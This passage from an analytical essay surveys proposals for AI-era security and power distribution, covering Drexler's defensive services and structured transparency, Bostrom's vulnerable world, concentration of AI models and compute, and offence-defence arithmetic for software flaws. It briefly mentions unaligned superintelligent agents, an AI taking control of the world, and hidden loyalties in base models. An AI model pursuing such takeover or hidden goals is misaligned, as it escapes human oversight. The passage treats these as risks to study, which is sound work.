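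Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the thesis sociologically underdeveloped. He objects that in its feedback loops each loss of influence only causes the next, as if people would watch their own decline without organising against it. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People may also react to what they expect, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank will fail. Jedlička therefore expects sudden reversals and major social conflict, perhaps before AI has replaced many workers. That makes a gradual, uninterrupted loss of influence less likely, but a violent struggle over automation would also be a harm that nobody intended.

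Davidson suggests that because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it unfolded and respond with better knowledge and better AI. But resistance works best early, while dockers can still close a port by refusing to work and a government will still bargain with taxpayers because it needs their taxes. By the time everyone sees the danger, most people may have little left to bargain with.

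## Drexler's proposed answer: defence, verification and shared gains

Drexler's main answer to hostile people and states is to build strong defences before anyone attacks. He sketched the idea in about five pages in section 32 of his 2019 report, and has developed it since 2024 in a series of essays. The essays add a way for rivals to check on one another and reasons they might want to.

### Defences prepared in advance

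Drexler wanted security "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors", which covers terrorist groups and invading armies as well as the unaligned superintelligent agents in the title of section 32. He pointed out that people already rely on defensive services such as the police, military intelligence and arms control. But many of the weapons states call defensive can also be used to attack. A state that builds missiles to deter its neighbour frightens the neighbour into building more, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Drexler wanted services that could only defend.

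Drexler's first step is a contest between two groups of AI services, a "red team" that invents attacks and a "blue team" that invents ways to stop them. The contest is simulated, so its organisers can deliberately make it unfair. Drexler suggested letting the attackers' weapons work better than real ones would, while giving the defenders far more equipment. For example, the organisers might simulate 1,000 drones attacking a power station and assume that nobody can jam them. If 5,000 interceptors can still stop the drones, and the owner installs 10,000, the station has a margin for things nobody thought of. Drexler wanted the contest to cover nearly every weapon that could ever exist, at least as a design. This would be very hard to achieve, because nobody can list the attacks that the red team has failed to imagine.

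Governments would then install the winning defences before attackers had the weapons, and afterwards watch for physical threats and block them. Drexler wanted surveillance to establish a reliable upper limit on what untrustworthy people could physically do. To rule out a bomb large enough to destroy a stadium, for instance, the police might only need to know that nobody has collected enough explosive, and could ignore people's politics. Crude blocking measures might involve force or strict limits on what people may own, but Drexler expected well-designed ones to be milder.

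These defences would do little about some of the harms that worry his critics. Section 32 deals with physical attack, so fraud and propaganda need some other remedy. An official can forge messages to divide an opposition movement without building a weapon, and the police can arrest its organisers with the weapons they already have.

Drexler also relied on "unopposed preparation", which is more plausible against machines than against people. A dangerous agent that does not exist yet cannot interfere with the defences, but a rival state can see a huge military programme and may sabotage it or attack before it is finished.

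### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

Surveillance that limits what a terrorist can build may also reveal a lot about everyone else. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes to avoid this with structured transparency, which combines several controls on information so that monitoring reveals only agreed facts to agreed people. Census offices already do this when they publish statistics but restrict the queries researchers can run on the underlying records.

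In an invented example, two rival countries agree not to build long-range attack drones. Each has 40 factories that could make them and wants to keep its other products secret. A scanner at each factory gate takes an image of every crate that leaves, and a sealed computer compares the images with a list of drone parts. Once a month the computer sends the other country one word, either "clear" or "match". The other country never sees the images, so it does not learn what the factory makes or who buys it. This is an extreme form of automated redaction, which removes sensitive details before anyone sees the data.

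The computer has a query filter that accepts only the agreed question. Without this filter, inspectors could learn a great deal from a few harmless-looking questions. If they could ask whether a crate weighed more than a given amount, ten answers would be enough to pick out one weight from 1,024 possibilities, because each answer would halve the number left. Drexler therefore also recommends a "query budget", which limits how many questions anyone can ask. In this example, the budget is 12 questions a year for each factory.

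The computer erases each image after 90 days, so a later government cannot search through years of records. If the computer reports a match, somebody has to look at the image to check whether it made a mistake. Opening the image takes three digital keys, one for each country and one for a neutral inspector. The country that owns the factory can withhold its key, but its rival would draw conclusions from the refusal.

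If the computer wrongly reported a match in one check out of 100, the 480 checks a year in each country would produce about five false alarms. The scanners would miss an undeclared forty-first factory. To detect one, the countries could have another sealed computer add up all purchases of a part that every such drone needs, and report only whether the total fits the declared uses.

Hostile states have accepted similar arrangements before. Drexler mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could do. They also left their silos visible to satellites. He also cites surveillance flights with restricted cameras, although the treaty on those flights dates from 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up.

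AI might make such arrangements more flexible. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that secure AI intermediaries could handle information that is now too sensitive for the parties to share. An AI inspector might recognise an unfamiliar drone design that a check against a fixed list of parts would miss. But both countries would then have to trust it to judge correctly as well as to keep their secrets. Drexler acknowledges that trust and reliability become harder to achieve as these systems grow.

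### Why rivals might agree

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) argues that much greater resources would weaken the motive to fight over shares. If AI could make the total a thousand times larger, a country would gain much more by securing a reasonable share than by risking a war for most of it. This is plausible for leaders who mainly want wealth, but Drexler admits that the desire for power over other people "remains problematic". A ruler who wants a neighbour's territory might refuse any amount of money instead. A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible has no use for a share, so only the defences would stop him.

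Drexler next argues that no state can be confident of winning an AI race. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025), he points out that researchers may be working in secret, that new algorithms can suddenly reduce the computing power needed, and that weapons often perform unexpectedly in real wars. Governments also do not know how much their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Better intelligence would remove some of this uncertainty, but a government could never be sure how much was left.

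A clear lead could be even more dangerous than uncertainty, because a nuclear state that expected to lose permanently might attack while it still could. Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could destroy unprotected electronics, including those in data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A government might gamble that its enemy would retaliate only in kind.

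In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) puts rough numbers on the choice. If both sides cooperate, each gains 95. If one side dominates, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. A state that expected a race to end with one side dominating would need to be more than 97.5% sure of winning to prefer racing. But a promise to cooperate would not be enough. If a state expected its rival to keep the promise, it could gain 100 instead of 95 by breaking its own, and the rival would lose 100. Drexler's remedy therefore needs inspections to expose cheating, and defences good enough to stop a cheater from winning a war.

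Drexler thinks leaders fail to consider this kind of cooperation mainly because they believe secure defences are technically impossible, but also because their armed forces are organised around winning. He therefore recommends that a state that sees the opportunity pressure its rival to accept an agreement that benefits both, an approach he calls coercive cooperation. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish the rival, and carrying it out may do the threatening state too much harm. A warning describes what will happen anyway, for example that if both countries keep building secret weapons, neither will be able to tell when the other is about to attack.

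According to Drexler, a rival that understands that mutual security is feasible but still refuses it "signals potential hostile intent", and the other side would naturally prepare for war. This could go badly wrong if a government refuses because it thinks the inspectors are spies, since from outside its refusal would look the same as a plan to attack.

### Plans for a late change of mind

Drexler (2024) considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he recommends that analysts prepare detailed plans that leaders can adopt later, when the risks of a race have become too obvious to ignore. Meanwhile, experts from rival countries would discuss the plans informally. When leaders changed their minds, the factories and laboratories built for the race could start producing defensive systems, so arms companies and military agencies would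 not have to oppose the change to protect their own future. Drexler thinks the change might take years, or only months if AI advances very quickly.

Drexler expects defence to win through quantity, even if each defensive weapon is less effective than the weapon it has to stop. Suppose an interceptor costs as much as an attack drone, and it takes five interceptors to stop one drone. In an unrestricted race, the attacker can win by spending slightly more than a fifth as much as the defender. But if an agreement limits each country to 1,000 attack drones and allows unlimited interceptors, 5,000 interceptors will be enough and 20,000 will be very safe. Neither country could rely on that limit without inspections. It is also doubtful that this approach would work in software, where *AI Security Policy* (ekr, July 2026) says attackers currently have the advantage.

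The order in which the technologies arrive is a more serious problem. In his essay on the arms race, Drexler expects AI to produce provably secure software first, then structured transparency, and later an enormous increase in manufacturing. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on all the others. For a while, then, states could build huge numbers of weapons but would not yet have the defences. Drexler accepts that an offensive arms race may come first and suggests that it could lay the foundation for the defensive phase. Leaders would have to decide to favour defence after their countries had gained these capabilities, but before anyone had used them to attack.

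Other states must also still be able to bargain by then. If one country or company had pulled far ahead, it could build defences for itself and leave everyone else exposed. Rivals must also be willing to accept checks by each other. In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

Waiting to reach an agreement may suit governments better than their citizens. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, a late agreement might protect countries from one another, but by then their citizens could no longer demand much from their governments.

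### Who would control the defences

A security system that can stop every attacker can also enforce tyranny. Its designers want it to work whatever its targets think, and it would work just as well against people resisting a dictator. If the official who broke up the opposition movement controlled the system, the movement's members could not overthrow him by force, because the system exists to prevent such attacks. If machines did the work, he also would not need to worry about officers refusing to storm a parliament.

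In section 32.6, Drexler acknowledged that impartial security services raise questions about policing, constitutions and how different systems of law could coexist, but he left these questions open. Earlier in the section, he also set aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people want and do, which are the main questions when the danger comes from people.

Drexler then criticised a different plan, in which an AI agent with human values takes control of the world. He argued that people would never trust the agent or agree on how to define those values, and that powerful states would probably attack before it could take over. Much of this also applies to a worldwide security system, because people would have to agree on what counts as a threat, and states might attack the system before it was complete. Drexler could fairly reply that it is easier to agree about physical security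 than about the ideal future. Almost everyone wants to stop an engineered plague, but people disagree much more about whether to stop an armed rebellion, especially if the government has just cancelled an election.

Drexler's most useful protection against such abuse is structured transparency. In *Security without Dystopia*, he sketches a system for detecting terrorist plots within a country. AI services search detailed records inside a secure computer and report only specific threats. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about a case, and strong evidence unlocks more information, much as it might lead a court to issue a subpoena. Under these rules, an official could not simply browse the opposition's phone records.

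However, somebody has to write the list of threats, and if the official can add "unlawful assembly" to it, the services will search the same records for people planning a rally. The system also hides some of the clues behind each report to protect bystanders, which could make it hard for a suspect to show that the report was wrong.

*Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* calls a related difficulty the "recursive oversight problem". Anyone appointed to oversee sensitive information learns even more than the people they oversee, so somebody has to watch the overseer. *LLM-Secured Systems*, which discusses using language models to control access to private data, warns that authoritarian regimes could use such systems to consolidate power, although democracies might use them to improve accountability.

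Governments can also remove safeguards and keep the surveillance. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe ThinThread, a monitoring system that William Binney started while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It filtered the data it collected and automatically encrypted information about individuals. Investigators could read that information only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. A government may find it particularly easy to drop such protections after an attack, when frightened voters want the police to see everything.

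In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler imagines AI services that monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene to prevent an engineered pandemic, and he admits that this "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". He responds that advanced AI will be necessary to govern transparency and the use of power. That may be true, but it leaves open who should direct the AI.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

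Nick Bostrom described this danger more explicitly in 2019, when he proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis, as quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and people have very different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

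Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of 50 million would contain 50 such people. The threat of prison would not deter those willing to die, so the police would have to stop every one of them in advance.

Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" to show what this might require. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output in total. It blurs faces until an investigator needs them, and other monitors watch the officers. Even this extreme scheme therefore uses some of the controls that Drexler recommends.

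Bostrom combined this kind of policing with strong global governance, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others. He accepted that surveillance could help dictators survive, and that a world government captured by the wrong people might never allow an alternative. He said the case for these measures becomes stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, but did not say whether the protection would be worth the risk.

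Drexler's approach is more attractive than the panopticon because it tries to monitor dangerous capabilities and leave most people alone. But it only works if making a weapon requires something unusual. Monitors can watch the relatively few machines that make DNA. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb with what is in an ordinary kitchen, they would have to watch what people did in their kitchens. In the worst version of Bostrom's world, Drexler's surveillance would become much like the panopticon.

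Bostrom considered it an open question whether we live in a vulnerable world, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that we do not. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that scientists should keep exploring basic science openly and aggressively forever. He wants protection that preserves most of the benefits of a liberal society, and suggests "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible solution.

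### Watchers that watch one another

Peterson and colleagues want to avoid putting one government in charge. They reject ordinary top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. Citizens could watch the authorities in return, which would limit the abuse but destroy everyone's privacy. They prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to humans until someone breaks a rule agreed in advance. The monitors would also watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. This proposal develops the "active shield" that Drexler proposed in 1986.

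Anyone could examine the defence system's design, and several powers would switch it on at the same time. Its computers would have to be unhackable, since an intruder might otherwise take control of the whole defence. Peterson and colleagues think that most of the techniques for building such computers have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that the world has invested trillions of dollars in software that does not use them.

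Even this system would have what they call "an effective monopoly of force". Sharing control of that force makes abuse harder, but can also prevent the system from acting when it should. Suppose five states hold keys and each decides wrongly one time in ten, whether the request is an abuse or a response to a real attack. If all five must agree, they will approve one abuse in 100,000 but fail to respond to 41% of real attacks. If any three can act, each kind of mistake happens less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the states decide independently, but three close allies would not, and they could use the system to dominate the other two.

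Reaching the day when everyone switches the system on may be harder still. Whichever state finishes first could deploy its defences alone and then attack without fearing retaliation. Its rivals would know this and might strike first, even if nobody had wanted a war. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and "see no simple answer" to it. Structured transparency could help if it let each state check how close the others were to finishing and was in use well before the defences were ready.

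A balance among five governments would still do little for an opposition movement within one of them. The other four might well ignore the arrest of its members, particularly if they wanted the same freedom to deal with their own opponents. To protect the movement, a domestic court or parliament would also need a key, along with AI services good enough to check the government's claim that it was stopping an attack.

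## Whether control of AI services will be dispersed or concentrated

A court can use AI to check a government's claims only if it can get services nearly as good as the government's own. Drexler's CAIS model is compatible with both many competing suppliers and a single owner, so it doesn't settle whether a court could get such services.

### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) gives an economist's reasons for expecting many suppliers. He calls innovation lumpy when a single advance puts one group far ahead of everyone else, and a task lumpy when dividing it among several services would make the work much less efficient. Ten people can easily split the work of packing a thousand parcels, but ten authors writing a chapter each are unlikely to produce a good novel.

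Hanson had argued for years that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small AI project to suddenly overtake the world. He read Drexler's report as a similar argument about tasks. If tasks divide easily, separate firms can supply the pieces, and no single piece is broad enough to be very dangerous.

He compared the fear of one giant AI system to Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry, and that the monopolists would merge until a few firms ran everything. Most scholars now doubt that unregulated firms would grow so large. They study how firms choose between doing a job themselves and buying it from others, a choice known as "make versus buy". A firm tends to do a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy. For example, a law firm writes its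 own arguments but buys its electricity.

Hanson therefore thinks that anyone who fears large AI firms should start by removing the rules that help technology firms grow large. One of his examples is the fixed cost of complying with regulation. If a safety law costs every developer £5 million a year, it will take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in £10 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in £10 million. A law against misuse could unintentionally concentrate the industry in this way.

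The history of ordinary firms is only partly reassuring, because governments have also deliberately limited them, as when an American court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. A government that depends on one AI company for most of its work might find it much harder to limit that company.

### One costly model under many services

In a 2023 update of the CAIS model, Matthew Barnett argued that the shift from specialised systems to large general models, which developers can adapt cheaply to many tasks, favours a few large suppliers. In his hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. Automating ten tasks would cost $10 trillion from scratch but about $1 trillion with the general model. The first task costs the same either way, but once somebody has paid for the general model, almost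 every other task becomes affordable at once.

Few firms can afford to develop a base model. Barnett expected a developer working at a hundredth of the leader's scale to have almost no customers. He still expected specialised services, because a small model adapted for translation costs less to run than a general one. Services could therefore look as varied as Drexler imagined even if nearly all of them were built on a handful of base models. Any flaw or hidden loyalty in a base model would spread to the services built on it, but a government could supervise a few developers more easily than thousands.

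Single general models have so far handled a wider range of tasks than Drexler's report suggested, but innovation has not put any of the leading companies far ahead of the others. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index combining many tests, with Google's best model close behind. Customers have few suppliers to choose from, but these three companies, each of which paid for its own general model, have reached about the same level.

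Automated research could change that, because when progress accelerates, the same delay means a larger gap in ability. METR, the evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. On that estimate, a three-month lead now means about the same gap in ability as a six-month lead did before. But METR examined only Anthropic, and if Anthropic's competitors have accelerated equally, the three companies may stay level with one another while pulling away from everyone else.

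Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that agents can yet do open-ended research. When they had leading agents attempt it, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because an AI system can save human researchers a lot of time on well-specified tasks without coming up with good ideas itself. If agents learn to choose what to investigate, the case for expecting one laboratory to get far ahead of the others will be much stronger.

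### Slow adoption and time for checks

Having the best model does not by itself give anyone power over an economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them, and products from the slower process by which people and organisations change their habits. Electricity took almost 40 years after Edison's first power station to clearly raise productivity, mainly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff before they gained much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

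Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent success came from cases that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals that have read about such failures will want long trials before they trust the next product.

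If this is right, a company with an outstanding model would have to win over hospitals, banks and ministries one at a time. Meanwhile, its rivals could catch up and legislators could write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control and the largest economic effects to take decades.

The argument from slow adoption is stronger for the economy as a whole than for the parts of it that a plotter needs. A president who wants to seize power needs only the police, the army and perhaps the broadcasters, and he can order some of them to adopt a service within days. Fraudsters can also skip long trials, because they lose little when a tool fails. Slow adoption may therefore delay the careful organisations that are supposed to act as checks more than it delays the people they are meant to restrain.

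In their essay of November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still expect human institutions to set the pace, but they don't rely on the delay alone. They call resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. A resilient hospital, for example, can treat patients from paper records while its computers are down, regardless of who attacked it or which model they used. This fits their expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available, in which case society can't rely on alignment or on keeping models away from dangerous people.

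Resilience to a seizure of power is harder to arrange, because an executive that wants to be free of checks on its power is unlikely to fund them willingly. Such resilience might mean that local officials can count votes without the central government's software, or that courts keep their own copies of the laws and their own means of reaching the public.

### Four layers of control

People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated often have different parts of the industry in mind. At least four things can be held by a few actors or by many: chips and data centres, frontier models (the most capable ones), the applications built on those models, and the right to decide who may use them.

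Computing power is very unevenly spread between countries. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much heat its cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. They estimated that its chips could do the work of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030 under American export controls.

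Comparing two sites understates the computing power Chinese developers can use. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, China has remote access this year to foreign machines equivalent to about 1 million H100s, or about twelve times the Huawei site. That access may grow to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But the owners of rented machines can end the rentals, and their governments can order them to do so.

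Frontier models are less concentrated than this hardware would suggest. SpaceX owns the largest data centre, but it developed neither of the models that shared first place in October. Chinese developers have released open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best American ones.

Far more firms can supply applications than models, since a firm with ten programmers can adapt a model it could never have trained. In a November report, two committee chairmen found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen thought the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo eleven days after the report, but it was about six months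 behind the best closed models.

The right to grant access can be concentrated even when everything else is dispersed. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the American government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled the models for every customer within hours. Anyone who had built a service on them lost it that day, however many competing applications there were. The government could do this without owning the models or the data centres.

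A downloaded model gives its user some protection against such orders, because no one can switch it off remotely. But an opposition movement that downloads a model with a trillion parameters will probably have to rent a machine to run it on, and the police may pressure the machine's owner to cut off access.

### Falling prices and the distance to the leader

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could get 75% on a science test for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

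Suppose the official who broke up an opposition movement spent £1 million on AI services to do it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the movement could buy equally good services for about £77,000 after one year and £6,000 after two, but by then the official would have better ones. Cheap services help the movement most with tasks where, past some point, better services add little. For example, once the movement can reliably check who sent a message, the official gains very little from a more eloquent forger.

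The price falls fastest just after someone first reaches a level of ability, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. That would make a lead short-lived, provided that the leader sells the ability rather than keeping it to itself. A reader of their article pointed out that investors' money may also account for some of the fall, since AI companies have been selling at a loss.

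Lower prices don't necessarily help the leaders' rivals, either. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks they make open models less of a threat to the leading companies, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. OpenAI sold both the expensive and the cheap model in the science example. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put more weight on competition from open models. They found that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money, and discussed the fear that models will become a commodity with thin profits for everyone who makes them.

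In a struggle over power, how far open models lag behind the leader matters more than their price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag shows no clear trend.

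Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open models performed as the closed leaders had six or seven months earlier. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test, while top American models averaged 76.2%. A single average lag can therefore understate how far open models trail in hacking, a skill that both a plotter and a criminal would want.

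Test scores can also make a trailing model look closer to the leading ones than it is. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects what people found difficult at the time it was written. They say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although Raschka puts it only about four months behind on test scores.

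Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders with much less domestic hardware. Rented machines and efficient algorithms probably explain part of this. In their report, the chairmen also attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, for instance by training a new model on an American model's answers. They were arguing for American alternatives, so they had a reason to stress this. But to the extent that they are right, followers keep up partly because leaders sell access to their best models, and they could not copy a model this way if its developer kept it private.

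The supply of open models may also be less secure than it looks. The chairmen describe the release of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say the phase of making money from it has begun. A developer that gives away models to win users can stop once it has those users. Copies already downloaded would still work but would fall further behind newer models each month.

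### Dispersal helps attackers too

Dispersing control of AI services equips people who could stop a would-be ruler, but also criminals. Critics who worry mainly about coups therefore want developers to share their best services, while those who worry mainly about misuse want them restricted. No single policy can fully satisfy both groups.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to decide how many organisations should hold a very dangerous service. Suppose that each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and that a sole holder has a 10% chance of seizing power, which is halved if the number of holders doubles. With one holder, the total risk is about 10%. With ten holders it is about 2%, because misuse and seizure each contribute about 1%. With 100 holders it is about 10% again, nearly all from misuse. In this example, keeping the service secret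 with one holder and letting anyone download it are both riskier than sharing it among ten, but the best number depends entirely on guesses that nobody can check in advance.

How widely control can safely be dispersed would also depend on the service. Millions of people could use a document translation service with little added danger, and restricting it would only weaken people who need it, but even ten holders of a service that designs viruses may be too many. A supplier of separate services could offer translation to everyone and virus design to a few laboratories, but anyone who downloads a general model gets both. Barnett's change to the CAIS model therefore affects policy as well as market shares.

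Who receives a service may matter more than how many do. If a developer gives its best model to courts, opposition parties, newspapers and auditors as well as to the government, it equips several groups that have reasons to watch one another, and it can still withdraw access from any group that misuses it. Releasing the weights would equip the same groups along with everyone else. The weakness of selective access is that somebody has to choose the recipients, and an official who intends to cancel an election would exclude the opposition.

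Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they have good reason to be cautious about openly releasing one with new and dangerous abilities. But a seizure of power may also be irreversible, and a company or government that gains a decisive lead while release is delayed has less reason to share. Caution about release is safer if the lead stays small enough for others to insist that the leader share.

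### Measuring the hidden lead

The most useful figure would be the lead of the best private models over the best public ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. He counts the 93 days from the public release of the matching Claude model, so if Anthropic had already had it for two months, open developers were about five months behind the company. A two-month delay is realistic, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, about two months before it put a model of the same class on general sale.

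For each level of ability, developers could record when an internal model first reached it, when customers could first buy it, and when anyone could first download it. They would need separate records for hacking, persuasion and AI research, because the delays may differ between these abilities as much as they do for open models. An outside auditor could publish the intervals between the dates without revealing how the models work. Steady intervals of a few months would support Hanson's view that innovation is not very lumpy. A growing delay between the first two dates would suggest that laboratories were keeping more for themselves, which no price index or test of public models would show.

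Auditors could not rely on time alone, because if research accelerates, an interval of three months covers more progress each year. They would also have to estimate what a laboratory gains during that interval. The amount of computing matters too, since a company might use the same model as its customers but run a million copies on its own research or lobbying, while a court could afford ten. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre but not whose work it is doing.

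Companies that rely on a model could test how dependent they are by switching to another supplier for a day and measuring how much of their work still gets done. A bank that can switch in an afternoon is in a much stronger position than one that needs six months, whatever the suppliers' market shares. Governments could require hospitals and power companies to run such tests, and could also run them themselves.

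The hidden lead will be the hardest of these to measure because those who know its size have good reasons to conceal it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying it could help other developers speed up. Publishing dates and scores would reveal much less than publishing methods, but a company can't be expected to volunteer even dates and scores if its rivals keep theirs secret.

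## Whether AI services help attackers or defenders more

Sharing AI services widely is much safer if they make attacks easier to stop than to carry out. Security scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for the resources a successful attack takes compared with those needed to prevent one. AI probably has no single balance, because the same general model might help a bank keep thieves out of its computers and do little for a city facing an epidemic.

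### When both sides try harder

When better services go on sale to everyone, both attackers and defenders become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found but the software's maintainers have not.

Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If they search independently, the defender will on average miss a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws the attacker finds, which leaves the attacker with A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With 100 flaws, if each side finds ten, the attacker has nine zero-days on average. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero.

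Equal investment in finding software flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Two people who search a large program briefly will seldom find the same flaw, so the attacker can use most of the flaws he finds. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where a defender with too few troops has to leave gaps along the border but can hold all of it once he has enough.

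An attacker often needs only one flaw, so these averages understate the risk to the defender. Suppose, for example, that each side independently finds each of the 100 flaws with probability q. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is q(1 − q), so the chance that the attacker holds at least one zero-day is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^100.

| Chance of finding each flaw (q) | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one |
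|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

Even if the attacker and the defender both improve from finding half the flaws to finding 99% of them, the attacker will probably still have a way in. The defender has to find 999 of every 1,000 flaws to be as safe as when neither side could find many.

The example assumes that the two sides search independently, which is probably too pessimistic if both use the same few AI models and so tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that such overlap favours the defender. The example also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, which is too optimistic for most software. Its most important assumption is that the defender repairs every flaw as soon as she finds it.

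Suppose instead that the defender has repaired only half of the flaws she has found. The attacker then has about 38 usable flaws at q = 0.5 and about 50 at q = 0.99. Better searching helps him at every value of q, so there is no phase that favours defence. More generally, if she repairs a share r of the flaws she finds, he has 100q(1 − rq) usable flaws on average. That number starts to fall before q reaches 1 only if r is greater than a half.

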